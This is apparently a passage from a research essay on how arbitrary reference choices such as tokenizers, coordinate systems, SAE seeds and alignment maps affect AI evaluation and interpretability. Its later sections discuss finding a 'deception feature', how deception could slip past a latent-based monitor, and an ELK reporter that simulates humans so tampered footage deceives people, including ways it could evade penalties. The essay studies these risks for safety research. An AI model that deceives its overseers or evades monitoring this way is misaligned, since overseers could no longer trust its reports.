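*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) measures one such effect, which is how much more or less probability a model gives to the characters of a word like "hello" when the word is a single token than it would if the word had to be split. Simply comparing words inside and outside the vocabulary would be misleading, because the words inside are more common.

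Byte-pair encoding adds tokens to the vocabulary in order, and the developer's choice of vocabulary size sets an arbitrary cutoff. Candidate tokens just before and just after the cutoff are much alike, so a sudden jump in probability at the cutoff must come from being in the vocabulary. In a model with 57 million parameters and a vocabulary of about 32,000, the average log-probability was −7.72 nats just inside the cutoff and −10.60 just outside (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With this difference of 2.88 nats, being in the vocabulary made the same characters about 17 times as likely. With 850 million parameters, the difference was about 1 nat, or a factor of 2.7.

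Lesci and colleagues prove that the effect would be zero for a perfect model, which fits the theorem about the limit. But during training, the effect fell sharply and then slowly grew again, even as the model's predictions improved. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to the models developers have.

Other researchers keep the model fixed and change how they split its input into tokens. Zheng and colleagues tested three models on 20 benchmarks, first with random tokenizations and then with the text split into single characters. The models had not seen such tokenizations in training. The table shows what share of their usual performance the models kept.

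| Model | Random cuts | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Models without instruction training wrote nonsense when given text split into single characters, so most of this robustness comes from the later stages of training. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) studied smaller changes in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, splitting one token at a time. The median split lowered the log-probability of the expected continuation by 0.11 nats and the worst lowered it by 4.02 nats, but 39% of splits made the continuation more likely. Safety training can also depend on the usual tokenization, so a model's good behaviour may not fully carry over to other tokenizations of the same text.

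The way a tokenizer splits numbers can greatly affect a model's measured accuracy at arithmetic. The Llama 3.1 tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. The value of the first group therefore depends on how many digits the number has. Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right instead, as 1, 000 and 000. Llama's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2% without retraining. *Tokenization counts* (2024) had found a similar improvement in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by adding commas to the numbers. An evaluator who used only the standard format would have seriously underestimated what these models could do.

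The tokenizer can also affect which methods a network learns. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) compares networks trained to add six-digit numbers. A network trained with three-digit tokens learned to represent a number's remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, but a network trained with most numbers as single tokens did not.

### How deep a few tokens is

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) measured the KL divergence between safety-trained models and their original versions at each token position in a reply, and found most of it at the first few positions. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) uses the same kind of measurement to argue that its training method has a deeper effect, because the divergence stays high throughout the reply.

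Both comparisons are between a model and its own starting point, so the tokenizer is the same. Comparing depths across model families is harder because their tokenizers can differ. If safety training changes only the first 20 characters of a reply, the depth is 5 tokens when a token averages four characters, and 20 when each character is a token. The claim that the change is near the beginning depends less on the tokenizer than the token count does. In a reply of 2,000 characters, the change is in roughly the first 1% of the tokens either way.

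### A new tokenizer for the same text

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it announced that a new tokenizer would turn the same input into roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens, depending on the content. The programmer Simon Willison reports a similar change for Claude Sonnet 5, which, according to its documentation, uses about 30% more tokens than Sonnet 4.6 for the same text. The list price per token stayed the same, apart from an introductory discount.

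A fixed token budget therefore holds less text in the newer version. At the top of Anthropic's range, 10,000 new tokens hold as much text as about 7,400 old ones. An evaluator who keeps the same token limit for both versions allows the newer model less text.

The effect depends on how tight the limit is. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that raising a limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved 197 of 512 answers and made none worse. In another test, the answers with limits of 1,024 and 4,096 tokens agreed on 99.47% of 1,319 questions. Reasoning models often need far more tokens. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) found that the accuracy of Phi-4-reasoning, which used about 6,066 tokens on average, fell from 72.23% to 53.48% with a limit of 1,024. A solution that took 900 tokens with an old tokenizer would fit within that limit, but with a new tokenizer that produced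 30% more tokens, it would need 1,170 and be cut off before the answer.

Trends in reasoning length have the same problem. A new model's reasoning can have 30% more tokens without containing more text if the tokenizer has changed. Anthropic also said that Opus 4.7 thinks more at higher effort levels, so an increase in its token count may reflect both the tokenizer and longer reasoning. We can separate the two by recounting every model's output with a single tokenizer, as *Beyond Model Scaling* (2026) does.

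Correcting for tokenizer differences often changes token counts only slightly. *OckBench* (2025) recounted one model's complete outputs with the tokenizers of several mainstream models, and the totals differed by at most 10%. The difference can be larger, as Anthropic's figure of up to 35% shows, and single words can vary far more. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) found that "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes between 4 and 9 tokens. But models can differ much more than this in how much they write. Phi-4-reasoning used about 16 times as many tokens as Phi-4 on the same kind of problems.

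Tokens are sometimes a better unit than characters. A language model normally runs its whole network once for each token it writes, so cutting the same text into more tokens gives the model more steps of computation. The number of tokens is therefore a fact about a particular system when the question is how many steps it can take before it answers. Characters are still the right measure of how much text a monitor has to read.

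## Reading features and algorithms out of a neural network

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to explain a model's behaviour from its *activations*, the numbers it computes between input and output. They want to know, for example, whether a model internally represents a statement as false while asserting it. Writing activations as numbers requires a choice of coordinates, much as splitting text into tokens requires a choice of tokenizer, and a network can compute the same outputs in many coordinate systems.

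### Rotating the residual stream

For each token, a transformer carries a list of numbers from layer to layer, called the *residual stream*. Each layer reads the stream through one matrix, computes something, and adds the result back through another. If $x$ is the stream, a layer computes

$$x' = x + W_{\text{write}}\, f(W_{\text{read}}\, x).$$

Let $R$ be a rotation, so that $R^{\top}R$ is the identity. Replace $x$ with $Rx$, $W_{\text{read}}$ with $W_{\text{read}}R^{\top}$, and $W_{\text{write}}$ with $RW_{\text{write}}$. The layer now computes

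$$Rx + RW_{\text{write}}\, f(W_{\text{read}}R^{\top}Rx) = Rx' .$$

The new stream is the old one rotated. If we also rotate the matrix that turns tokens into activations, and undo the rotation in the matrix that produces the output, every output probability stays the same. Transformers usually rescale the stream to a standard length before each layer. A rotation doesn't change lengths, so the rescaled stream is still the old one rotated, provided we first move any multipliers for single coordinates into $W_{\text{read}}$.

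Take a stream with two coordinates and the rotation

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8\\ 0.8 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rotation turns the activation $(5, 0)$ into $(3, 4)$. A unit that reads the stream with weights $(2, 1)$ gets $2\times5 + 1\times0 = 10$. After the rotation its weights are $(0.4, 2.2)$, and it still gets $0.4\times3 + 2.2\times4 = 10$. The claim "the second coordinate is zero on this input" is true of the original network and false of the rotated one, although the two networks give the same output on every input. Claims about single coordinates of the residual stream therefore have the grade *none* over the class of rotations. A claim about a direction remains true if we rotate the direction along with everything else.

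### Where the coordinates do matter

The function $f$ inside a layer usually treats each coordinate separately, so we can't rotate its input without changing what the network computes. For example, ReLU leaves $(0, 5)$ as it is, but if we first rotate it to $(-4, 3)$, ReLU gives $(0, 3)$, and rotating back gives $(2.4, 1.8)$. In general, we can only reorder the hidden units of a ReLU layer or rescale them by positive numbers, as in the examples of sharp and flat minima. A claim about one hidden unit is therefore much less arbitrary than a claim about one coordinate of the stream.

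Training can favour particular coordinates even when the function the network computes doesn't. Plain gradient descent takes equivalent steps in all rotated coordinates, but the steps of the popular optimiser Adam depend on the coordinates, because it divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. If the gradient is $(5, 0)$, Adam's first step is in the direction $(1, 0)$. In the rotated coordinates the gradient is $(3, 4)$ and Adam steps in the direction $(1, 1)$, whereas rotating its earlier step would give $(0.6, 0.8)$. In 2023 Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found that a few coordinates of the residual stream in trained transformers have unusually large values, and they considered Adam the most likely cause. Such coordinates are evidence about how the network was trained, but the network still computes the same function as its rotated copy.

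### Angles between directions

Researchers often compare two directions by their *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Rotations preserve it, but other linear maps can change it. In its last step, a language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of a vector $\lambda$ for the context and a vector $\gamma$ for the token. For any invertible matrix $A$, not just a rotation, we can replace $\gamma$ with $A\gamma$ and $\lambda$ with $(A^{-1})^{\top}\lambda$, and all the scores stay the same.

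Suppose that changing a word from male to female moves $\gamma$ in the direction $(1, 0)$, and changing it from English to French moves it in the direction $(0, 1)$. These have a cosine similarity of 0. With

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

they become $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, with a similarity of 0.71. The model's predictions cannot tell us whether it represents gender and language as unrelated.

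Cosine similarity depends on an *inner product*, a rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number. Park, Choe and Veitch proposed choosing this rule by meaning. In their *causal inner product*, directions should be at right angles if the concepts can vary freely of each other, as gender and language can. They estimate it as

$$\langle a, b\rangle = a^{\top}\Sigma^{-1} b,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the token vectors, a table of how their coordinates vary together across the vocabulary. Changing coordinates turns $\Sigma$ into $A\Sigma A^{\top}$, and the matrices cancel:

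$$(Aa)^{\top}(A\Sigma A^{\top})^{-1}(Ab) = a^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}b .$$

The result is the same for every $A$, but other inner products have this property too. If we weighted tokens by how often they occur instead of counting each one once, we would get a different $\Sigma$, and the resulting inner product would also be the same for every $A$. The reason to prefer the one Park and colleagues chose is the assumption that freely varying concepts are independent across an evenly weighted vocabulary, which is a claim about language.

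### Learning a dictionary of features

Single hidden units often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for better units of analysis. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry, called a *latent*, has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which is the direction it adds. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active latents.

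Some researchers hoped an SAE could list every feature in a model, which might let them verify that the model "will never lie". For this to work, the list must reflect the model rather than arbitrary choices made in training the SAE. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training SAEs that differed only in the random *seed* used to set their starting weights.

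The order of a dictionary's entries is arbitrary, so they paired the latents of two SAEs with an algorithm that maximizes total similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. This threshold allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees, while the angle between two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions is almost always close to 90 degrees.

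SAEs trained with different seeds shared only 30% of their 131,000 latents on the language model Llama 3 8B, and 42% of about 32,000 latents on the much smaller Pythia 160M. Adding more seeds turned up more matches, but slowly. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of the unshared latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted its activity well. The latent paired with it in another SAE responded to word fragments, often in other languages. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap.

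### Blue squares and Einstein

Changing the size of the dictionary also changes which units it contains. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) looked for a unique, complete set of units that can't be divided further. They inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a method they call *stitching*. If adding a latent improves reconstruction, it carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If reconstruction gets worse, the latent overlaps with some already in the smaller SAE and can replace them.

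Larger sparse autoencoders (SAEs) contained both latents that resembled those in smaller SAEs and latents that did not. On GPT-2, for example, an SAE with 1,536 latents had one for "make sure" that resembled nothing in an SAE half the size. The smaller SAE reconstructed activations noticeably worse when that latent was active, so small SAEs are incomplete.

Large dictionaries have a different problem. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, needs two active latents to represent a blue square. A dictionary with nine, one for each combination, needs only one. Training rewards having few active latents, so an SAE with enough latents may learn "blue square" instead of "blue" and "square". Whether the compound or its parts is simpler depends on what we count, as with "Minnesotan" weather.

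Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the first one's decoder vectors to break up such compounds. A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into parts that included scientists, Germany, famous people and words starting with a capital E. The second SAE's latents resembled those of an ordinary SAE of similar size. But they accounted for only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, so the larger SAE's latents aren't simply combinations of the smaller one's. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

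### Unstable latents in stable subspaces

A later study found less discouraging results. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in a new run. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. In their main setting, 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable.

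Removing the stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable latents are active less often. Descriptions of unstable latents mostly concerned surface features of text, such as particular strings of letters.

The unstable latents' individual directions changed between runs, but together they filled much the same *subspace*, the set of all points that can be reached by combining them. Two SAEs can cover one plane with different pairs of directions, just as two maps can cover one city with differently angled grids. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data. They gave 80 known features their own directions and placed another 20 in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but each latent for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of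 the time. This shows that a crowded subspace is enough to cause instability, though there may be other causes in real models.

The amount of instability depends on how the SAE enforces sparsity. ReLU SAEs pay a penalty for activity, TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the largest activations, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent. Gerasimov and colleagues compared them with the same dictionary size:

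| Type | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

An earlier report found that more than 90% of latents on GPT-2 were shared, but it used small ReLU dictionaries, so it doesn't contradict the 30% on Llama. More training doesn't remove the instability, since the unstable share in the main TopK setting levelled off at about 8%. But Gerasimov and colleagues built a more stable dictionary with little loss of accuracy by pooling latents that many runs had found.

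### Whether removing a feature has the same effect

Two latents can add the same direction and still be active on different inputs, so *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) compares the effects of removing matching latents in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. For each sampled latent, Li subtracted its contribution at one layer, ran the rest of the model, and recorded the change in the output. Li then did the same with the matching latent from another seed. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

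| Model, layer and dictionary size | Pairs that passed | Latents that passed with all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6, 6,144 latents | 12% | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11, 6,144 latents | 41% | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, 3,072 latents | 70% | 368 of 640 |

No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or matched latents with those of an SAE whose directions had stayed random, so the agreement is real. But similar directions don't guarantee it, since 208 of the 512 pairs with encoder and decoder similarities above 0.7 failed in the first setting.

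A formula for the error at the edited layer explains why the standard is demanding. Let $c$ be the similarity of the two directions, $\rho$ the similarity of the latents' activity across inputs, and $r$ the ratio of their strengths. The squared error, as a share of the first latent's squared contribution, is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho .$$

With equal strengths, the error is 0.38 when $c = \rho = 0.9$, above the limit of 0.25, and about 0.2 when $c = \rho = 0.95$. Comparing the error with the limit correctly predicted the effect on the output for nearly every pair. We can't assume the percentages hold for language models, but the distinction between matching directions and matching effects applies there too.

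### Claims about a deception feature

Suppose a developer finds a latent that is active when a language model deceives its users, and calls it the "deception feature". The label alone is weak evidence. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and automatic methods still produced descriptions that scored well, though hardly any latents were stable. Better evidence would be that the latent reappears across seeds and dictionary sizes, and that removing it changes deceptive behaviour the same way each time. The developer could then claim that the direction has this effect, regardless of which dictionary suggested it. Calling it *the* deception feature would be a further claim, because a larger SAE might split it into a latent for flattery and another for false excuses.

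The claim that a model *lacks* a deception feature is much harder to support. If a real feature has a 30% chance of appearing in any one SAE, and the runs are independent, one SAE will miss it 70% of the time and five will all miss it 17% of the time. The chance for a deception feature could easily be lower than 30%. If deception is rare in the text used to train the SAE, the relevant latent will seldom be active, and unstable latents tend to be the less active ones. Running more seeds also can't reveal a feature that this kind of SAE never represents as a single latent.

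The same problem affects monitoring. If a known deception latent is inactive, the model may be honest, or it may be representing the deception through other latents in the same subspace. A monitor that covers the whole subspace would depend less on the seed, provided its developers had found the right subspace.

### Whether a rock computes

Some researchers want to identify the algorithm a network runs as well as its features. To do so, they need a rule for matching the algorithm to physical states or activations. Philosophers were debating such rules long before anyone applied them to language models.

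In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton (a machine that moves between a limited number of states) if the rule for matching the object's physical states to the automaton's states is loose enough. Suppose an automaton alternates between states A and B. A rock never returns to exactly the same physical state, so its states at four successive moments, $s_1$, $s_2$, $s_3$ and $s_4$, are all different. If we define A as "$s_1$ or $s_3$" and B as "$s_2$ or $s_4$", the rock goes through A, B, A, B. John Searle made a similar argument in 1992.

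David Chalmers replied that an object implements a computation only if it would also have followed the computation's rules from other states and inputs. This condition is still too weak for simple automata, because an object with a clock and a dial could meet it under a suitable labelling. Chalmers therefore required the computation's state to have several parts, each matched to a separate part of the object, with the parts affecting one another as the computation specifies. The rock's four successive states don't have this structure.

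*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) makes this idea precise using *causal abstraction*. Neural networks suit this method unusually well because we can set any activation to any value and see what happens.

### Swapping values inside a network

In one example task, the input is four symbols, and the answer is "yes" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. One algorithm computes whether the first pair matches, then whether the second does, and then whether these two results agree.

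To test whether a network uses this algorithm, we run both on two inputs. The base input, AABB, has two matching pairs, so the answer is "yes". In the source input, ABCC, the first pair doesn't match. We run the algorithm on AABB but replace its value for "the first pair matches" with the value from ABCC, which changes its output to "no". Then we make the same swap in the network by copying the activations that supposedly hold this value from its run on ABCC into its run on AABB. If the network's output matches the algorithm's for every pair of inputs and every variable, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Researchers report the share of swaps for which the outputs match as the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

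It is hard to decide which activations hold which value. The strictest rule assigns each variable its own set of neurons. A looser rule lets us first recode the activations with a one-to-one function, called an *alignment map*, and then divide the new coordinates among the variables. We swap some of these coordinates and convert back to the original activations. Researchers trained a network on the four-symbol task and found no match between its neurons and the algorithm's variables, but found a good match after rotating the activations. Since a rotation can leave a network's function unchanged, it would be odd to forbid rotations.

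More general recodings are harder to accept. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that stores whether the first pair matches and the final answer, but not whether the second pair matches. We can still recover that value, because the second pair matches if and only if the two stored values agree. A one-to-one recoding therefore turns this circuit into the algorithm above, just as one turned "rainy" into "hot if and only if Minnesotan". But to change only the recoded value for the first pair, we have to rewrite how the circuit computes its answer. Geiger and colleagues define implementation relative to a class of permitted maps, and the class is a reference choice.

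### Maps that fit any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved what happens if we permit every one-to-one map. Any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, for swaps between values that real inputs produce. The theorem has four other conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
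- Different inputs always produce different activations.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons at the right stages to match the algorithm's order of steps.

The proof works regardless of how the network solves the task. Because activations differ for every input, the map can identify the input from its activation, look up the value that the algorithm would compute for it, and place that value in a separate coordinate. After a swap, the map back can pick an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm requires.

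In experiments that went further than the theorem, Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. Their algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible enough map, the results of swaps matched the algorithm's predictions essentially 100% of the time, even in language models with random weights. Those models can't do the task at all, so the map had learned to do it instead.

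This is Putnam's argument again, but with added requirements about interventions and separate parts. Those requirements rule out the crude labelling used for the rock, but a sufficiently complicated map can still supply the computation. The claim that a network uses one algorithm rather than another has the grade *none* over the class of all one-to-one maps.

### Many circuits in a small network

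Even without flexible maps, one network can have many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. We can compute XOR as "$a$ or $b$, but not both", or as "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$". The two methods use different intermediate steps but always give the same answer.

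The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to search thoroughly. They first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that compute XOR correctly when everything else is removed. They found 85 circuits. Each had an average of about 536 consistent readings of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 readings. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that match each algorithm's steps. They found 159 placements that passed every swap, including some for each algorithm.

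The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the cause. Large language models perform many tasks at once, so we can't extrapolate from these counts to them. But in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

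Simplicity didn't single out one explanation in Méloux and colleagues' experiments, and they doubt that we should reject an explanation just because it uses one more neuron than an entirely different one. They also consider the view that several explanations are acceptable as long as each lets us predict and control the network's behaviour. That view is reasonable for an engineer who wants to change one behaviour, but less reassuring for an auditor who wants to rule out a hidden procedure, because finding one valid circuit doesn't show that the network has no other.

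### Restricting the maps

The obvious reply to Sutter and colleagues is to permit only simple maps. Most researchers allow only rotations or other linear maps, on the hypothesis that networks store information along directions. The architecture gives this hypothesis some support, since each layer reads the residual stream through a matrix. Linear maps also work better in practice. In the experiment with names, their accuracy rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible maps were near-perfect from the start. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also limits how much its linear maps can stretch activations.

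Allowing only linear maps can be too strict. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store a symbol's identity in a direction and its position in the size of the activation, and a linear map can't separate the two. As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues call the choice of maps a dilemma because linear maps may miss what a network represents, while unrestricted maps will let us find whatever we look for.

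A map that works only by looking up familiar inputs will fail on new inputs, whatever class it comes from, so testing on new data offers some protection. The accuracy of the flexible maps fell sharply when they were tested on names that weren't in the data used to find the maps.

Linear maps can also find variables that a network doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a sentence's subject is "man" or "woman" and the model has to choose between "is" and "are". Suppose one coordinate, $g$, is 3 for a woman and −3 for a man, and later layers ignore it. Another, $n$, controls the verb, which is plural when $n$ is above zero. All the subjects are singular, so $n$ is −1.

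Now use the coordinates $u = g + n$ and $v = g - n$, which are the old axes turned by 45 degrees, apart from scale. For the man, $u = -4$ and $v = -2$. For the woman, $u = 2$. If we copy the woman's $u$ into the man's sentence and convert back, we get $g = 0$ and $n = 2$, so the verb becomes plural. The two sentences have different values of $u$ because of gender, but changing $u$ while keeping $v$ fixed also changes $n$, which has nothing to do with gender. The swap therefore wrongly suggests that the model has a rule that women take plural verbs.

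Sutter, Yao and colleagues proved that an invertible linear map can do this whenever a network has two suitable directions and the inputs are separated clearly enough along them. They proved a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and a natural guess is that it stores whether to carry a one. Using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, they located a variable that behaved as if it stored this, which a researcher could easily take for a discovery. For example, replacing the variable's value in "27 and 64" with its value from "18 and 11", where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Swaps of this kind produced the intended answer with high accuracy.

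Changing the two dimensions that the map found reliably changes the answer by ten. But the model still added correctly 98.8% of the time with those dimensions deleted, compared with 99.1% with two random dimensions deleted. A network can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this doesn't prove that the model never uses those dimensions, but it does make it unlikely that they hold the carry its addition depends on.

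## Translating concepts between a human's and an AI's model of the world

Even if we could read every variable in an AI system's model of the world, we would still have to work out which of them, if any, corresponds to "person" or "diamond". The system may divide the world into concepts that don't match ours, so a goal or question in our terms may refer to nothing in its model. Searching for a "diamond" feature may not help, since the features that sparse autoencoders find vary with the random seed. The reference choice here is the set of concepts a model uses, which training determines.

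### A vault and two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the problem with an AI system that guards a diamond. A *predictor* takes camera footage and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage, and the system takes the actions that lead to footage they like. Some actions might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The footage would look fine, but the predictor must have represented the tampering in some form to predict that footage correctly.

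Developers could try to extract this knowledge by training a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" by reading the predictor's internal state. They can train it only on cases where people are sure of the answer, and at least two kinds of reporter would answer correctly in all of those cases.

- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into human concepts. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator finds the points that contain the diamond and checks whether they are in the room.
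- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the footage.

The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers only when the footage would fool a person, which is when we most need the truth. If people mislabel some training cases, the human simulator fits the data better because it copies their mistakes.

### Penalising complexity

Since the training data can't distinguish the two reporters, developers might penalize complexity. The translator seems simpler because it only has to define each human concept in terms of the predictor's variables, while the simulator has to contain a whole human model of the world and a procedure for reasoning with it.

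The translator's length depends on how the predictor encodes the world, but the simulator's doesn't. Suppose the simulator takes a million bits. If the predictor tracks solid objects, the translator might take 10,000 bits, and the penalty selects it. If the predictor tracks physical fields, the translator has to build atoms from fields, then molecules, then objects. If that takes three million bits, the penalty selects the simulator, even if the two predictors make identical predictions.

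As in the invariance theorem, the translator grows by at most the length of a converter from the second predictor's variables to the first's. But the converter is a translation between two models of the world, and it isn't guaranteed to be short. Armstrong and Mindermann could test whether a language was reasonable by writing four short operations in it. To run a similar test on a predictor, we would first have to understand it.

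Christiano and colleagues found a counterexample to each of the other penalties they tried. A penalty on computing time can favour simulating a person over translating, even though the translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed. If the training questions are easy for a person, simulating the person can take less time than searching a huge predictor for the relevant variables.

Another proposal treats dependence on the encoding as a sign of honesty. If we rearrange the predictor's internal variables without changing its predicted footage, the translator produces nonsense, but the simulator's answers stay the same because it reads only the footage. Developers could penalise reporters that work with many different predictors. A simulator could escape this penalty by storing a description of one predictor and giving nonsense answers with any other. The description can be short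 even for a predictor with very many variables, if the variables all follow the same few laws of physics.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. A reporter that simulates a person can also earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations the person would consider possible.

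These counterexamples show that none of the penalties works for every possible predictor, but not that ordinary training would produce a simulator. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that even the simplest training method would produce a translator, and they were unsure whether mismatched concepts made up 5% or 50% of the remaining difficulty.

### Natural latents

Some concepts may be translatable whatever other concepts a model uses. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when this is guaranteed. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to two sets of observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each agent explains the observations with a *latent variable*, a quantity that the agent's model uses but that nobody observes directly. Alice's latent is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

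- **Mediation.** Once we know the latent, $X_1$ tells us nothing more about $X_2$.
- **Redundancy.** We can work out the latent from $X_1$ alone, and also from $X_2$ alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium nearly meets both conditions. We can estimate it accurately from either of two well-separated portions of the gas, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing more about one portion from the motion of the molecules in the other.

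The main theorem is that any mediating latent determines any redundant latent. Suppose $\Lambda$ mediates and $\Lambda'$ is redundant. Then we can calculate $\Lambda'$ from $X_1$ or from $X_2$, and the two results are always equal. But given $\Lambda$, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so the two results are too. Two quantities that are always equal can be independent only if they are constant. So once we know $\Lambda$, only one value of $\Lambda'$ is possible.

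The theorem also tolerates errors. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$ be the number of bits of information that $X_1$ and $X_2$ still share when we know $\Lambda$. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$ be an upper limit on the uncertainty about $\Lambda'$, in bits, when we know only one of the two parts. The average uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ given $\Lambda$ is then

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \;\le\; \varepsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\varepsilon_{\text{red}} .$$

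Bob's latent determines Alice's if Alice's is natural and Bob's mediates between the same two parts. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob can use $X_1$ itself as a latent, because it trivially mediates. Alice's latent must then be a function of $X_1$, and by the same argument a function of $X_2$, which makes it redundant. If both agents use natural latents, each determines the other, so the two differ only in how they label the same values.

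### Two thousand flips of a coin

Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be separate batches of 1,000 flips each. Bob's latent is the bias, which mediates exactly between the batches, so $\varepsilon_{\text{med}} = 0$. Alice records only the median of the first batch, that is, which side came up more often.

The first batch determines Alice's variable exactly, and the second usually gives the same majority. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. As a rough check, 1,000 flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the majority is substantially uncertain only when the bias is between about 0.47 and 0.53. About one bit of uncertainty remains in that 6% of the range, which averages to about 0.06 bits overall. By the theorem, Bob's bias determines Alice's majority to within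 $0 + 2 \times 0.058$, or about 0.12 bits.

We can translate Bob's latent into Alice's but not the reverse, because biases of 60% and 90% give the same majority. Alice's variable also fails to mediate between the batches. Even if we know that heads were in the majority, seeing 900 heads in the first batch leads us to expect about 900 in the second. By a rough calculation, the batches still share about 3 bits of information given the majority. Recording the bias to more decimal places would reduce this figure, but one batch would then determine the recorded value less reliably.

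### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the observations. In the vault example, the predictor is useful because it predicts better than people do, so this assumption fails for the footage as a whole. The agents may agree about some smaller set of observations, but the theorem then covers only latents for that set.

They also have to divide the observations into the same parts. If we divide a photograph of a bicycle into left and right halves, each half shows the colour of the frame, so the colour is redundant between them. If we divide the same photograph into its red, green and blue layers, the colour is not redundant, because no single layer reveals it. For 1,000 rolls of a biased die, Wentworth and Lorell recommend two blocks of 500, because their error bounds are poor when each roll is a separate part. The division is therefore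 a reference choice, even though the guarantee for a given division holds exactly for every mediating latent Bob might choose.

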